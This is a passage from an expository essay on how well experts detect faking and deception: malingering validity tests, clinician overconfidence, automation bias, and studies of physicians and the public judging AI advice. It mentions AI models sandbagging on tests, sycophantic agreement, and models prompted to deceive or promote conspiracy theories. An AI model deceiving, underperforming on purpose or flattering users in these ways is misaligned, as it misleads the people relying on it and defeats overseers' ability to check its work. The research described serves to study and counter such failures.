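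Cahalan, a journalist who had once received a false psychiatric diagnosis, found Rosenhan's private notes and interviewed some of the surviving volunteers. She could not confirm parts of the published account, and some of the volunteers and their stories seem to have been made up, according to Michigan Public (2019). She also compared the paper and Rosenhan's unfinished book manuscript with records and first-hand accounts. Undark (2019) reports that she concluded he had misrepresented some of the data and probably fabricated some.

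Rosenhan's numbers should therefore not count as evidence, including the 100% error rate that Isler still cited in 1997. Cahalan did find real volunteers, so at least a few people probably got into hospital by claiming to hear voices. This is an anecdote about a symptom for which the patient's word was the main evidence, at a time when the criteria for schizophrenia were looser than they are now. Research with standardized patients supports the modest claim that clinicians usually accept a faked symptom, and other people can check its methods.

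### Tests built to catch faking

Experts can know a field well without knowing what faked evidence in it looks like. A neuropsychologist learns what brain damage does to memory by seeing many people with brain damage, but seldom finds out which people faked successfully, because their files are mixed in with everyone else's. To find out what faking looks like, researchers have to ask people to fake symptoms and compare their results with those of real patients. They have used such comparisons to build validity tests, which can give clinicians the knowledge they don't get from experience. Performance validity tests check for poor effort on tests of ability, and symptom validity tests check for exaggeration in people's reports of their own symptoms, although many authors use "symptom validity test" for both.

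Many of these tests exploit fakers' mistaken ideas about brain injury. *Validation of a New Technique to Detect Malingering of Cognitive Symptoms* explains that all but the most severely injured patients largely keep basic attention, very familiar knowledge and the ability to recognise something they have just seen. People commonly assume that brain injury destroys these abilities, so fakers fail tasks that real patients pass. In Rey's 15-Item Memory Test, someone has ten seconds to study a card with 15 items and then draws them from memory. The test looks hard, but the items form three or four simple groups that most people can easily remember.

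Forced-choice tests add a statistical argument. In a version by Hiscock and Hiscock, the patient sees a five-digit number and, after a delay of 5 to 15 seconds, picks it out from two alternatives. There are 72 trials. A person with no memory of the numbers at all would have to guess every time and would get about 36 right. Suppose a patient gets only 24. The binomial distribution gives the probability that a guesser would do as badly as this or worse:

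P(X ≤ 24) = [C(72, 0) + C(72, 1) + … + C(72, 24)] / 2<sup>72</sup> ≈ 0.003

Here C(72, *k*) is the number of ways to get exactly *k* of the 72 trials right. Only about one guesser in 320 would score 24 or lower, and an honest patient who remembers even a few of the numbers is less likely to score that low. The best explanation is that the patient recognised many of the right numbers and chose the wrong ones. With the usual 5% threshold, any score of 28 or lower counts as below chance. The 0.003 is the probability that a guesser would score 24 or lower, not the probability that this patient is honest, which also depends on how common faking is. The same calculation could expose an AI model that underperforms on purpose in a multiple-choice test, if its score is far enough below chance.

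Williamson (2007), in *Neurocognitive impairment*, calls a below-chance score the closest thing to a gold standard for malingering, short of a confession. But few fakers score that low. Someone who deliberately answers a third of the trials wrongly and the rest correctly will score 48 out of 72, well above chance. Isler cites a simulation in which 54% of naive fakers and 90% of sophisticated ones scored at or above chance. In *The Effects of Coaching on the Sensitivity and Specificity of Malingering Measures* (2000), a forced-choice test set to minimize false alarms caught 31.6% of naive fakers and only 6.5% of those who knew that someone might be checking.

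Researchers can catch more fakers by comparing a patient's score with other patients' scores instead of with chance. Guilmette and Hart, who both worked on the 1988 study of children, gave the 72-trial test to people with brain damage and to psychiatric inpatients, and both groups had almost perfect scores. With their colleague Giuliano, they proposed treating 54 or fewer correct answers as faking, which would catch the patient who scored 48. But this method depends on the comparison group, since a patient with much worse amnesia than anyone in that group might score that low without faking.

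The table compares clinicians with several tests.

| Judge or test | Hit rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians warned about actors faking post-traumatic stress | 50% | 57% |
| Dutch neuropsychologists, from files and interviews | 53% | 20% |
| Rey's 15-Item Memory Test, in one study of clinical malingerers | 57% | 0% |
| b Test, a search for the letter *b* among similar letters | 77% | 17% |
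| Amsterdam Short-Term Memory Test, a forced-choice test | 77% | 2% |
| Pattern of results on a word-list memory test, with forewarned fakers | 85% | 0% |

The rows come from different groups of people, so small differences mean little, such as the one between the false alarm rates of the b Test and the Dutch clinicians. But the best tests detect more fakers than the clinicians did while flagging far fewer honest patients. If 10% of patients were faking, about 23% of those the Dutch clinicians suspected would be fakers, compared with about 81% of those who failed the Amsterdam test.

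Those figures probably overstate how well the tests work. Most of the fakers were volunteers following instructions, and Isler notes that such studies typically pay around $50 or less, whereas a successful lawsuit may bring millions. Other studies of Rey's test had hit rates of only 14.5% to 22.5%. Real claimants may also get coaching, and Williamson reports that people who know which tests to expect and how to approach them are harder to tell from genuine patients. Tests differ in how well they detect such people. The word-list test, on which it is less obvious how to fail convincingly, caught most of the forewarned fakers whom the forced-choice test missed in 2000.

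In *Performance of children on symptom validity tests*, Blaskewitz, Merten and Kathmann (2008) gave three validity tests to 73 German-speaking schoolchildren aged 6 to 11, some of whom were told to fake. All but one of the fakers failed at least one test. All but one of the children who made an honest effort and could read at second-grade level passed all three. None of the children had a brain injury, so the study can't show how many genuine patients would be wrongly flagged as faking. Still, its results are hard to reconcile with one reading of the 1988 results, that children fake too well for anyone to notice.

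A failed validity test shows that a patient's scores can't be trusted, but it usually doesn't show why. Williamson and his colleagues found that about half of patients with psychogenic seizures, which are caused by psychological factors rather than epilepsy, fail these tests. He thinks it unlikely that most of them are malingering. Someone with a real injury may also exaggerate it. To judge intent, a clinician has to consider the patient's incentives and whether the patient's complaints match their behavior.

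Validity tests can correct clinicians' judgment only if clinicians use them. In the Dutch study, 72% of the clinicians who answered a questionnaire said they added validity tests only in certain situations, and all of them listed the way a patient presents symptoms among the reasons. They were therefore using their own impressions, which are less accurate than the tests, to decide when to test. Of the 152 patients who had raised no suspicion, 14 failed both tests. A workshop handout from the American Academy of Clinical Neuropsychology, AACN (2025), repeats the academy's advice to use validity tests routinely, including with school-aged children.

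## Why experience raises confidence more than accuracy

The neuropsychologists in the Dutch study mostly gave validity tests to patients they already doubted. This approach makes sense only if clinicians know when to trust their impressions. Research on confidence suggests that they often don't, and that more information or longer practice can make people surer of a judgment without making it much more accurate.

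The best-known demonstration is Stuart Oskamp's 1965 paper "Overconfidence in Case-Study Judgments". Oskamp gave 32 judges (eight clinical psychologists, 18 graduate students and six undergraduates) the life story of a real man in four instalments. After each instalment, the judges answered the same 25 questions about the man's personality and behaviour, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. Each question had five options, so random guessing would get about 20% right.

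| What the judges had read | Average accuracy | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| A short sketch of the man | 26.0% | 33.2% |
| Plus his childhood | 23.0% | 39.2% |
| Plus his school and college years | 28.4% | 46.0% |
| Plus his army service and later life | 27.8% | 52.8% |

Confidence rose by almost 20 percentage points, while accuracy rose by less than two, an increase that could be due to chance. By the end, the judges expected to get about 13 of the 25 answers right and got about seven. According to the textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, confidence and accuracy were fairly close after the first instalment, but more than 90% of the judges were overconfident after the fourth. The judges also changed fewer answers over time, an average of 13 after the second instalment and eight after the fourth. They seem to have formed a picture of the man early and fitted the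 later material into it.

The gap may be smaller on other tasks, since these questions were hard and people are most overconfident on hard questions. Oskamp also varied how much his judges read about one man, which isn't the same as varying how long they had practised.

### What years of practice add

Spengler, White and colleagues (2009), in *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project*, combined studies of 4,607 clinicians and found that those with more training or clinical experience made more accurate judgments, but only by 0.12 standard deviations. At that rate, a randomly chosen clinician with more experience will be a better judge than a randomly chosen one with less about 53% of the time. Studies from 1997 to 2010, with 6,685 clinicians, gave a similar difference of 0.16 standard deviations.

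Many of these studies compared people who all had some training, which could hide what they had learned earlier. In 1988 Lambert and Wertheimer compared people with no clinical experience to people with a good deal of it, and found a difference of 1.71 standard deviations, one of the largest in the meta-analysis. One study isn't conclusive, but it fits the idea that clinicians learn a lot before becoming professionals and much less in the decades afterwards.

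Experts' confidence seems to develop differently from their accuracy. *Confidence and Certainty in Medical Diagnoses within Acute Healthcare* (Aiyer, Higham and Yeung, 2025) reviewed 77 studies of how sure clinicians are of their diagnoses. The 33 studies that analysed calibration provided little evidence that confidence matched accuracy, and experience did not reliably improve the match. Some clinicians, including trainees, were underconfident. The reviewers concluded that accuracy depends more on medical knowledge and the quality of the information gathered, whereas confidence depends more on years of experience and the quantity of information. In one experiment they cite, which resembles Oskamp's, clinicians became more confident when they received additional facts about a patient, even though the facts had no diagnostic value.

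In the review, experienced clinicians did seem better at recognising complicated cases and adjusting their confidence, and they were less inclined to read neutral information as support for their diagnosis. But most of the evidence comes from written cases, and Aiyer and colleagues did not grade the quality of the studies. In one comparison, nurses were less accurate and less confident in a realistic simulation than on paper.

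Clinicians who are more confident tend to be only slightly more accurate. *A Meta-Analysis of Confidence and Judgment Accuracy in Clinical Decision Making* (Miller, Spengler and Spengler, 2015) found a correlation of 0.15 between confidence and accuracy across 36 studies, which means that differences in confidence account for about 2% of the differences in accuracy.

### How sure people are about lies

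The link between confidence and accuracy is even weaker in lie detection. *The accuracy-confidence correlation in the detection of deception* (DePaulo, Charlton and colleagues, 1997) combined 18 samples and found an average correlation of 0.04, not distinguishable from zero. Judges were more confident when they knew the speaker well. They also tended to be more confident the more often they judged statements truthful, whether or not the statements were true.

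People may feel surest when they are believing a lie, so confidence can be a misleading guide to accuracy. In *Accuracy, Confidence, and Experiential Criteria for Lie Detection Through a Videotaped Interview*, Curci, Lanciano and colleagues (2019) found that when 50 people each watched ten interviews, greater confidence went with greater accuracy for truthful speakers but with lower accuracy for liars.

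One small study, *Strategic Interviewing to Detect Deception* (Masip, Blandón-Gitlin and colleagues, 2016), found a much stronger positive correlation between interviewers' confidence and accuracy, 0.47. In it, 22 psychology students questioned people suspected of stealing a wallet, some of whom had stolen it as part of the experiment. The students were right only 54% of the time. With so few interviewers, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.06 to 0.74. A more serious problem is that each student questioned about four suspects, who were either all guilty or all innocent. A student who believed everyone would have scored 100% with innocent suspects and zero with guilty ones, so these scores don't measure how well the students could tell the two apart.

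*Confidence Can Be Used to Discriminate Between Accurate and Inaccurate Lie Decisions* makes a better case for confidence. It notes that earlier research compared the accuracy of confident people with that of hesitant people. A colleague who has to act on a verdict may care more about whether a judge's confident verdicts are more accurate than the same judge's hesitant ones. The paper shows that, when people call someone a liar, their high-confidence decisions are more accurate.

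Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people separate signals from noise, predicts this result, but it predicts only a small benefit when the evidence is poor. Suppose that lies and truths are equally common, that the strength of the evidence follows overlapping bell curves of equal width for each, and that judges become more confident as the evidence moves away from the point where they are undecided. A judge who is right 54% of the time overall would then be right in about 62% of their most confident 5% of verdicts. If expert questioning raised overall accuracy to 77%, the judge would be right in about 98% of those most confident verdicts. Real judges will do worse, because things other than the evidence also affect their confidence.

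### Why mistakes don't feel like mistakes

In 1973 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the illusion of validity, the unwarranted confidence people feel when the information in front of them makes a coherent story. Kahneman had experienced it as a young psychologist in the Israeli army. He and his colleagues watched candidates for officer training tackle an obstacle field as a group and formed clear opinions about who would lead well. Months later, reports from the training school showed their predictions had been only slightly better than guesses. They accepted this but felt just as sure about the next group of candidates.

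Coherence is misleading partly because people treat clues that agree as independent confirmation. Suppose a judge has *k* cues, each of which has a correlation of *r* with lying, and any two of which have a correlation of ρ with each other. The best prediction from all of them together has a correlation with lying of

*R* = *r* × √(*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ))

If five cues each have a correlation of 0.2 with lying and are uncorrelated with one another, their combined correlation with lying is 0.45. If they are strongly correlated with one another (ρ = 0.8), the combined correlation is only 0.22, hardly better than a single cue. But correlated cues usually agree, and agreement feels more convincing than mixed signals. The claim, explanation and assured tone of an AI model's answer likewise all come from the same model, so their agreement is weak evidence that the answer is right.

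Expert knowledge may make a coherent story easier to find. In *Are Clinicians Better Than Lay Judges at Recalling Case Details?*, clinicians remembered more of the written cases than lay judges did, but they also had more false memories of a complicated case whose details didn't fit together. The study attributes these false memories to the clinicians' schemas, the general patterns that professionals learn and use to organise new information. A physician who knows the usual symptoms of an illness may "remember" one that the patient never had.

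People could correct such errors if they found out about them, but their own decisions often determine what they find out. In 1981 Bushyhead and Christensen-Szalanski reported that doctors at an outpatient clinic ordered chest X-rays only for patients with signs linked to some cases of pneumonia. The doctors could learn from the X-rays when they had wrongly suspected pneumonia, but not when they had missed it in patients without those signs, who were never X-rayed. Aiyer and colleagues add that clinicians who hear nothing about a patient may carry on as if they had heard good news.

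Experience is especially misleading when deception is rare, because a reviewer who believes every answer will nearly always be right. That record would make anyone confident, even though achieving it requires no skill at detecting deception.

Feedback can also be plentiful but misleading. The psychologist Robin Hogarth retold the story of an early twentieth-century physician known for predicting which hospital patients would develop typhoid. He made his predictions by feeling patients' tongues, and he didn't wash his hands between patients. The predictions came true because he was infecting people, and each success made him more confident in his ability.

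### When intuition deserves trust

Some experts do have reliable intuitions. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career studying errors in intuitive judgment, while Gary Klein had studied people such as firefighters, who often make good decisions in seconds without comparing options. The two psychologists had long disagreed about expert intuition, and in 2009 they tried to work out when it is reliable. Their paper, "Conditions for Intuitive Expertise: A Failure to Disagree", treats intuition as recognition: a cue in the situation reminds the expert of something they have learned. Intuition can therefore be trustworthy only if the environment contains stable cues to what will happen and the expert has had enough practice and feedback to learn them.

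The cues don't have to be perfect for people to learn from them. Poker involves a lot of luck, but the odds are stable, so a player can become skilled and still lose on many nights. Practice doesn't help without stable cues, because there is nothing to learn. Kahneman compared the results of 25 wealth advisers over eight years and found that none was consistently better than the others, though the advisers and their bosses believed they were using skill. Kahneman and Klein warned against treating confidence as a test of skill, because people feel it whether or not the conditions for learning the skill hold.

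Weather forecasters are unusually well placed to learn how accurate their confidence is. Weather follows physical regularities, and a forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain tomorrow knows by tomorrow night whether it rained. After a few hundred such forecasts, the forecaster can easily check whether it rained about 70% of the time. In the 1970s, Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler found that American forecasters' probabilities of rain were very well calibrated. *Overconfidence over the lifespan* cites their work as evidence that a lot of practice with clear, immediate feedback can reduce overconfidence, but adds that life rarely provides such feedback.

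Chess players have fixed rules and can review a lost game to find the mistake. Ruscio (2006) draws a similar lesson for clinicians from Scrabble, whose best players make near-optimal plays with apparent ease after extensive study and practice. A Scrabble player can look up a disputed word and see what each play scored.

A psychiatrist who predicts whether a patient will be violent within five years has much less to learn from. The outcome depends partly on events that haven't happened yet, such as a lost job or a new relationship. The psychiatrist learns of it years later, if at all, and treatment may have changed it. The same psychiatrist may be very good at noticing that a remark has upset a patient, because the patient reacts at once. Kahneman and Klein called this uneven skill "fractionated expertise" and thought professionals often don't know where their own skill stops.

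### What practice with AI models can teach

Judging whether a model is being deceptive meets neither condition well. Feedback is poor because successful deception leaves the reader with a false belief and no reason to revisit it. If a physician accepts the model's claim that a supplement treats anxiety, and the patient then feels better, the physician may conclude that the advice was good, although anxiety often eases without treatment. Sycophancy can even produce the kind of feedback the typhoid doctor received, because a physician may take the model's agreement with a hunch as confirmation.

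The cues are also less stable than in human lie detection, where they are already weak. Hartwig and Bond found that people's verdicts of deception correlate strongly (0.59) with an impression of incompetence, which a model that writes fluent medical prose seldom gives. An expert would have to learn new cues from the models themselves, and developers replace the models every few months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that even the capabilities of current models are getting harder to measure. A physician with a full list of patients has far less time than these researchers to keep up with new models.

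A rough calculation shows that even months of work give a reviewer few chances to learn what deception looks like. Suppose a reviewer reads 20 answers every working day for six months, about 2,600 in all, and 1% of them are deceptive. That makes 26 deceptive answers. Suppose also that a certain phrase appears in 60% of the model's deceptive answers and 40% of its honest ones. The reviewer can expect to see it in about 16 of the 26, compared with about 10 if it were equally common in both kinds of answer. Someone who had chosen this phrase in advance and kept a tally could just about detect the difference. But among 50 phrases unrelated to deception, about one would show as large a difference by chance. The calculation also assumes that somebody tells the reviewer about every deception, which doesn't happen.

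The next model may no longer use the phrase, or may use it habitually in honest answers too. The reviewer's sense of how often models deceive may be just as outdated, since the rates differed so much between models in the customer-service tests. In the worst case, the reviewer applies the confidence gained from practice on one model to another.

The conditions do hold for parts of an expert's work. A programmer who asks a model for a function can run it on inputs with known results and see within seconds whether it works. If the model reports that all the tests pass, the programmer can run them to check. Someone who does this many times a day can learn what sort of mistakes a particular model makes and which of its claims need checking, and can relearn this fairly quickly when the model changes. The same is true of calculations, references that a reader can look up, and proofs that a computer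 can check.

Even with code, the feedback covers only what the programmer runs. Code with a hidden security flaw may pass every test, and the flaw may go unnoticed until someone exploits it, perhaps years later. A failed test also doesn't show whether the model made an error or misled the programmer on purpose. Researchers can supply some of the missing experience by giving reviewers test cases with known answers.

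### Developers who misjudged their own speed

A METR experiment from the first half of 2025 shows how people with excellent feedback on one aspect of their work can misjudge another. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. For nearly all the tasks, the equivalent of a coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI tools, which at the time were mainly the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers estimated the effect as

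change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI forbidden) − 1

and adjusted for the difficulty of the tasks.

The developers had forecast that AI would reduce their time on tasks by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had reduced it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Outside experts had also predicted time savings, with economists expecting a reduction of 39% and machine learning researchers 38%.

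The developers had recorded the times themselves, but they did each task only once, either with AI or without it, so they never saw how long the same task would have taken the other way. They could see whether the code worked, but not whether AI had saved them time. After about 15 tasks each, roughly half of them with AI, their estimate of the time saved had changed by only four percentage points. The experiment wasn't about deception, and 16 people is a small sample, but it suggests that programmers' well-founded confidence about code may extend to questions on which they have had no feedback, such as whether a model is being honest.

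The slowdown itself was specific to the period studied. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports a follow-up, begun in August 2025, in which AI reduced the time taken by an estimated 18% among ten of the original developers and 4% among 47 new ones. Both confidence intervals include no effect (−38% to +9%, and −15% to +9%). The estimates probably understate the speedup, because some developers refused to take part if it meant working without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks that they didn't want to do without it. METR thinks AI was likely speeding developers up more by early 2026, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much.

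The tools have improved considerably since then. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people using the model Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. This pilot compared two models, so it doesn't show how much faster people work with AI than without it.

People's own estimates remain a poor substitute for such measurements. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. METR's own staff reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group in the survey. They may do different work, or give the 2025 result too much weight. METR leans weakly towards another explanation, that its staff made more accurate estimates because they knew how wrong the earlier developers had been.

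## How often domain experts catch false or misleading answers from AI

Researchers can test whether experts catch a model's mistakes by giving them a mix of right and wrong advice in their own field and recording what they do with it. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, did this with 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries, 20 of whom had at least ten years of experience after their residency. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw how an AI system called CORA had answered. CORA searches guidelines and a textbook for relevant passages, and a language model chooses an answer based on them. The physicians also saw the passages CORA cited, marked whether each one supported its answer, and then kept or changed their own answers.

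With CORA, the physicians' average accuracy across 736 decisions rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, because they corrected 110 of their own wrong answers and changed only 23 right answers to wrong ones. This doesn't show that they were good at catching CORA's errors, since CORA was right in 87.5% of the decisions and a physician who copied all its answers would have scored higher than the group did.

Chanda and colleagues measured accepting good advice separately from resisting bad advice. When the physician was wrong and CORA was right, the physician switched to CORA's answer in 110 of 171 decisions (64.3%). When the physician was right and CORA was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 31 of 48 (64.6%). Always copying CORA would give 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second, and always ignoring it would give the reverse, so the physicians were clearly using some judgment. But they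 still gave up a right answer for a wrong one about a third of the time. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment with licensing-exam questions, people who reported medical training gave up a right answer for a wrong one only 10.3% of the time, so the rate seems to vary a lot between tasks.

The study's counts also show how the physicians did overall when CORA was right and when it was wrong.

| | Decisions | Physician right before seeing CORA's answer | Physician right afterwards |
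|---|---|---|---|
| CORA right | 644 | 473 (73%) | 577 (90%) |
| CORA wrong | 92 | 48 (52%) | 31 (34%) |
| All | 736 | 521 (71%) | 608 (83%) |

In 44 decisions, the physician and CORA were both wrong at first, and the physician never reached the right answer. Physicians also abandoned 23 right answers, 17 of them after bad advice from CORA. In the other six, CORA had agreed with the physician, who changed the answer anyway.

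### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

The physicians' response to bad advice depended heavily on whether the cited passages seemed to support it. When CORA was wrong, physicians kept the right answer in 23 of 25 decisions (95% confidence interval 79% to 100%) if they thought none of the passages supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 (17% to 53%) if at least one seemed to. The samples are small and the confidence intervals are wide, but the intervals don't overlap.

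Paying attention to the passages was sensible, because they helped show whether CORA was right. Three physicians rated the passages for each of 192 questions. CORA was right on 143 of the 154 questions where most of the physicians saw at least one supporting passage, and on 25 of the other 38. If a hospital treated the lack of a supporting passage as a warning, it would catch 13 of the 24 wrong answers (54%) and raise a false alarm on 25 of the 168 right ones (15%). A warning would multiply the odds of an error by about 3.6, more than the 2.6 for the Dutch neuropsychologists' suspicions about their patients.

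But 11 of the 24 wrong answers came with a passage that seemed to support them. A passage can discuss the right disease and drug without containing the fact needed to answer the question. Chanda and colleagues conclude that the physicians didn't reliably notice when that fact was missing, and suggest that such a citation may be more dangerous than none because it makes the answer look verifiable.

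The experiment can't show that the citations caused the physicians to change their minds. The physicians rated each passage after seeing CORA's answer, so those already persuaded by the answer may have read the passages more generously, and those sure that CORA was wrong may have dismissed them. Researchers would have to randomly assign good and bad citations to the same answers to separate these explanations.

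The conditions also differed from those in a clinic, because Chanda and colleagues hid the titles of the sources and asked the physicians not to look anything up. No group reconsidered its answers without CORA, so some of the improvement may have come from simply thinking again.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it enough. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that researchers first described it in aviation and later found it among clinicians who used computerised advice. The dermatology physicians showed it only partly, since they rejected bad advice more often than they accepted it.

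In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which the review describes, radiologists came closer to simply deferring. The 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which they believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
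|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped here, though it hardly helps in lie detection. When the supposed AI product's suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists rated more than twice as many mammograms correctly as the least experienced. They could read a mammogram well enough to see that a suggestion didn't fit, even without special insight into the product. But they still rated most of these mammograms incorrectly.

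The product didn't exist, so the experiment measures how radiologists respond to advice they attribute to AI. It can't isolate the effect of that attribution, because nobody received the same suggestions from a human colleague. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) made this comparison with teachers in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* They showed teachers a piece of student work with a deliberately wrong mark and said that either a fellow teacher or an AI system had given it. Silicon Canals (2026) reports that 1,339 teachers in Greece took part, and that one script had four of its five parts ticked as correct, worth eight points in total, but a mark of five. Teachers could find this error by adding up the points.

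In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* (2026), teachers corrected overly generous marks about as often whether or not they thought the marks came from AI, but they were less likely to correct overly harsh marks if they thought AI had given them. The AI label widened the remaining gap between the teachers' revised marks and the fair mark by 22%. This is a relative figure, so it doesn't show how many marks stayed wrong. Both groups saw the same work with the same error, so the difference must come from what they believed about the source. Megalokonomou attributes this to people taking strictness in an AI system as a sign of competence.

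Younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those who described themselves as confident with technology were the least likely to challenge a harsh mark from AI. This is compatible with the result for radiologists, who can use long experience of reading mammograms to judge a wrong suggestion. Being comfortable with technology doesn't make it easier for teachers to add up marks, and may make them less inclined to try. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, similarly reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree more often with wrong AI output, and that people defer more as the output gets harder to check.

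Experts may feel just as sure when an AI system's advice is bad. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians diagnosed 62.5% of cases correctly when an AI system suggested the right diagnosis and 40.0% when it suggested a wrong one. They tended to be more confident with the system on than off, though the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Their confidence did not vary with whether the system was right, so it would have given a colleague little warning of the cases in which AI had misled them.

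### Training, explanations and fluent prose

Experts can miss AI mistakes even when they know that such mistakes happen. Maxim Topaz, who leads a team developing AI for healthcare at Columbia University, used an AI tool to polish a paper, and it inserted a reference to a source that didn't exist. He found out only when the journal asked about it. "I'm an AI researcher. I know about hallucinations," he told Fortune (2026), using the common term for things that models make up.

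*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2026) reports a randomized trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training in how language models work and how to evaluate their output. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as ordinary medical resources. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

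Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The flawed recommendations contained errors in only half of the cases, so if the two groups did equally well on the rest, the difference on the cases with errors would be about 28 points.

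The trial had no group without AI. The 14-point gap is therefore the difference between physicians given good advice and those given bad advice, and some of it may reflect help that the second group never received rather than harm from the errors. The trial also had no untrained physicians, so the training may have helped. But it didn't fully protect the physicians from the errors, even though they were free to ignore ChatGPT and to check its recommendations elsewhere.

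A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), gave 72 trained physicians recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with deliberate errors in three of six cases. Half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic-light signal and an accuracy score based on ratings from three other models. This half scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The warnings pointed to particular answers, which a general course on the weaknesses of language models can't do.

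Explanations might help experts catch wrong answers, since an expert who can see why a system reached its conclusion could notice a bad reason. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a 2023 test of this by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians judged whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Without AI, they were right about 73% of the time. An ordinary AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with a heatmap showing which parts of the chest X-ray the model had relied on.

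The researchers had also trained some models to be biased, including one that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Its heatmap could highlight low bone density, which is a sign of age but unrelated to pneumonia. The biased models lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points. With heatmaps, the clinicians recovered only 2.3 of those points, which could be due to chance, according to Healthcare Dive.

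The clinicians knew that pneumonia doesn't show in the bones, but to use that knowledge they had to work out what the heatmap meant and then conclude that the model was unreliable. Jabbour stressed that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it conveys. A heatmap is an unfamiliar kind of evidence, so a written explanation might be easier to criticise.

Written explanations pose a different problem because a wrong one can read as well as a right one. In a 2026 study from Radboud University, *Users' perception of chatbot language fluency and hallucination*, readers who had passed a quiz on the subject still mostly missed the errors in the chatbot's text. Passing a quiz takes much less knowledge than professional expertise, so the result is better evidence about informed readers than about physicians. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification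 tools help, researchers find*, reports that researchers at Penn State also found that ordinary users trusted a chatbot more when its style was more conversational, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong". Tools for checking the answers made users more sceptical.

### Explanations written to mislead

In these experiments, the errors were either a model's own mistakes or planted by researchers, and no model tried to persuade an expert of something false. Two other experiments, both large, used models instructed to mislead people, but the participants were members of the public.

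In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), 1,192 people each rated 20 statements, either news headlines or trivia, from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After rating each statement, they saw an AI system's verdict on it and could revise their rating. About half of the verdicts were deliberately wrong. Some participants saw only the verdict, while others also saw an explanation by GPT-3, which the researchers had prompted to complete sentences such as "This is TRUE because..." about false statements.

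A deceptive verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.72. In one example, the system supported a false headline about an event called "Abort-a-Palooza" by describing a bus tour and naming a city on its route.

Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. This difference may exaggerate how persuasive deception is, because an honest explanation can't move people much further if they already lean towards the truth, while a deceptive one can move them across most of the scale. The researchers had not planned this comparison.

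When a false headline came with a deceptive explanation, people who considered themselves knowledgeable about it believed it slightly more than others did. This could be an effect of overconfidence, because participants rated their own knowledge and nobody tested it. The result therefore can't show that real expertise makes people easier to deceive.

Some of the materials were also unreliable. The paper marks the trivia statement that an aeroplane's black box is black as true and labels the explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are orange. This item doesn't affect the results for headlines, but it shows how easily researchers can mislabel an answer when they build a test of deception.

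Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, used several recent models, which are far stronger than GPT-3. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for or against it. The models changed people's beliefs substantially in both directions, with no consistent advantage for the truth. People rated the model that promoted the conspiracy as more informative and said they trusted AI more afterwards.

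Costello and colleagues found that arguments against the conspiracy produced more large changes in belief than arguments for it, and that a later correction reversed the effect of the misleading conversation. Instructing the models to use only accurate information made them much less effective at promoting conspiracies, which suggests that much of their persuasive power came from false claims. GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote the theories.

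These participants had no special knowledge of the theories. A historian of the Kennedy assassination who talked to the same models might immediately recognise an invented document, or might be given a more sophisticated argument that used only real documents. Neither experiment can show which is more likely.

### From honest error to deception

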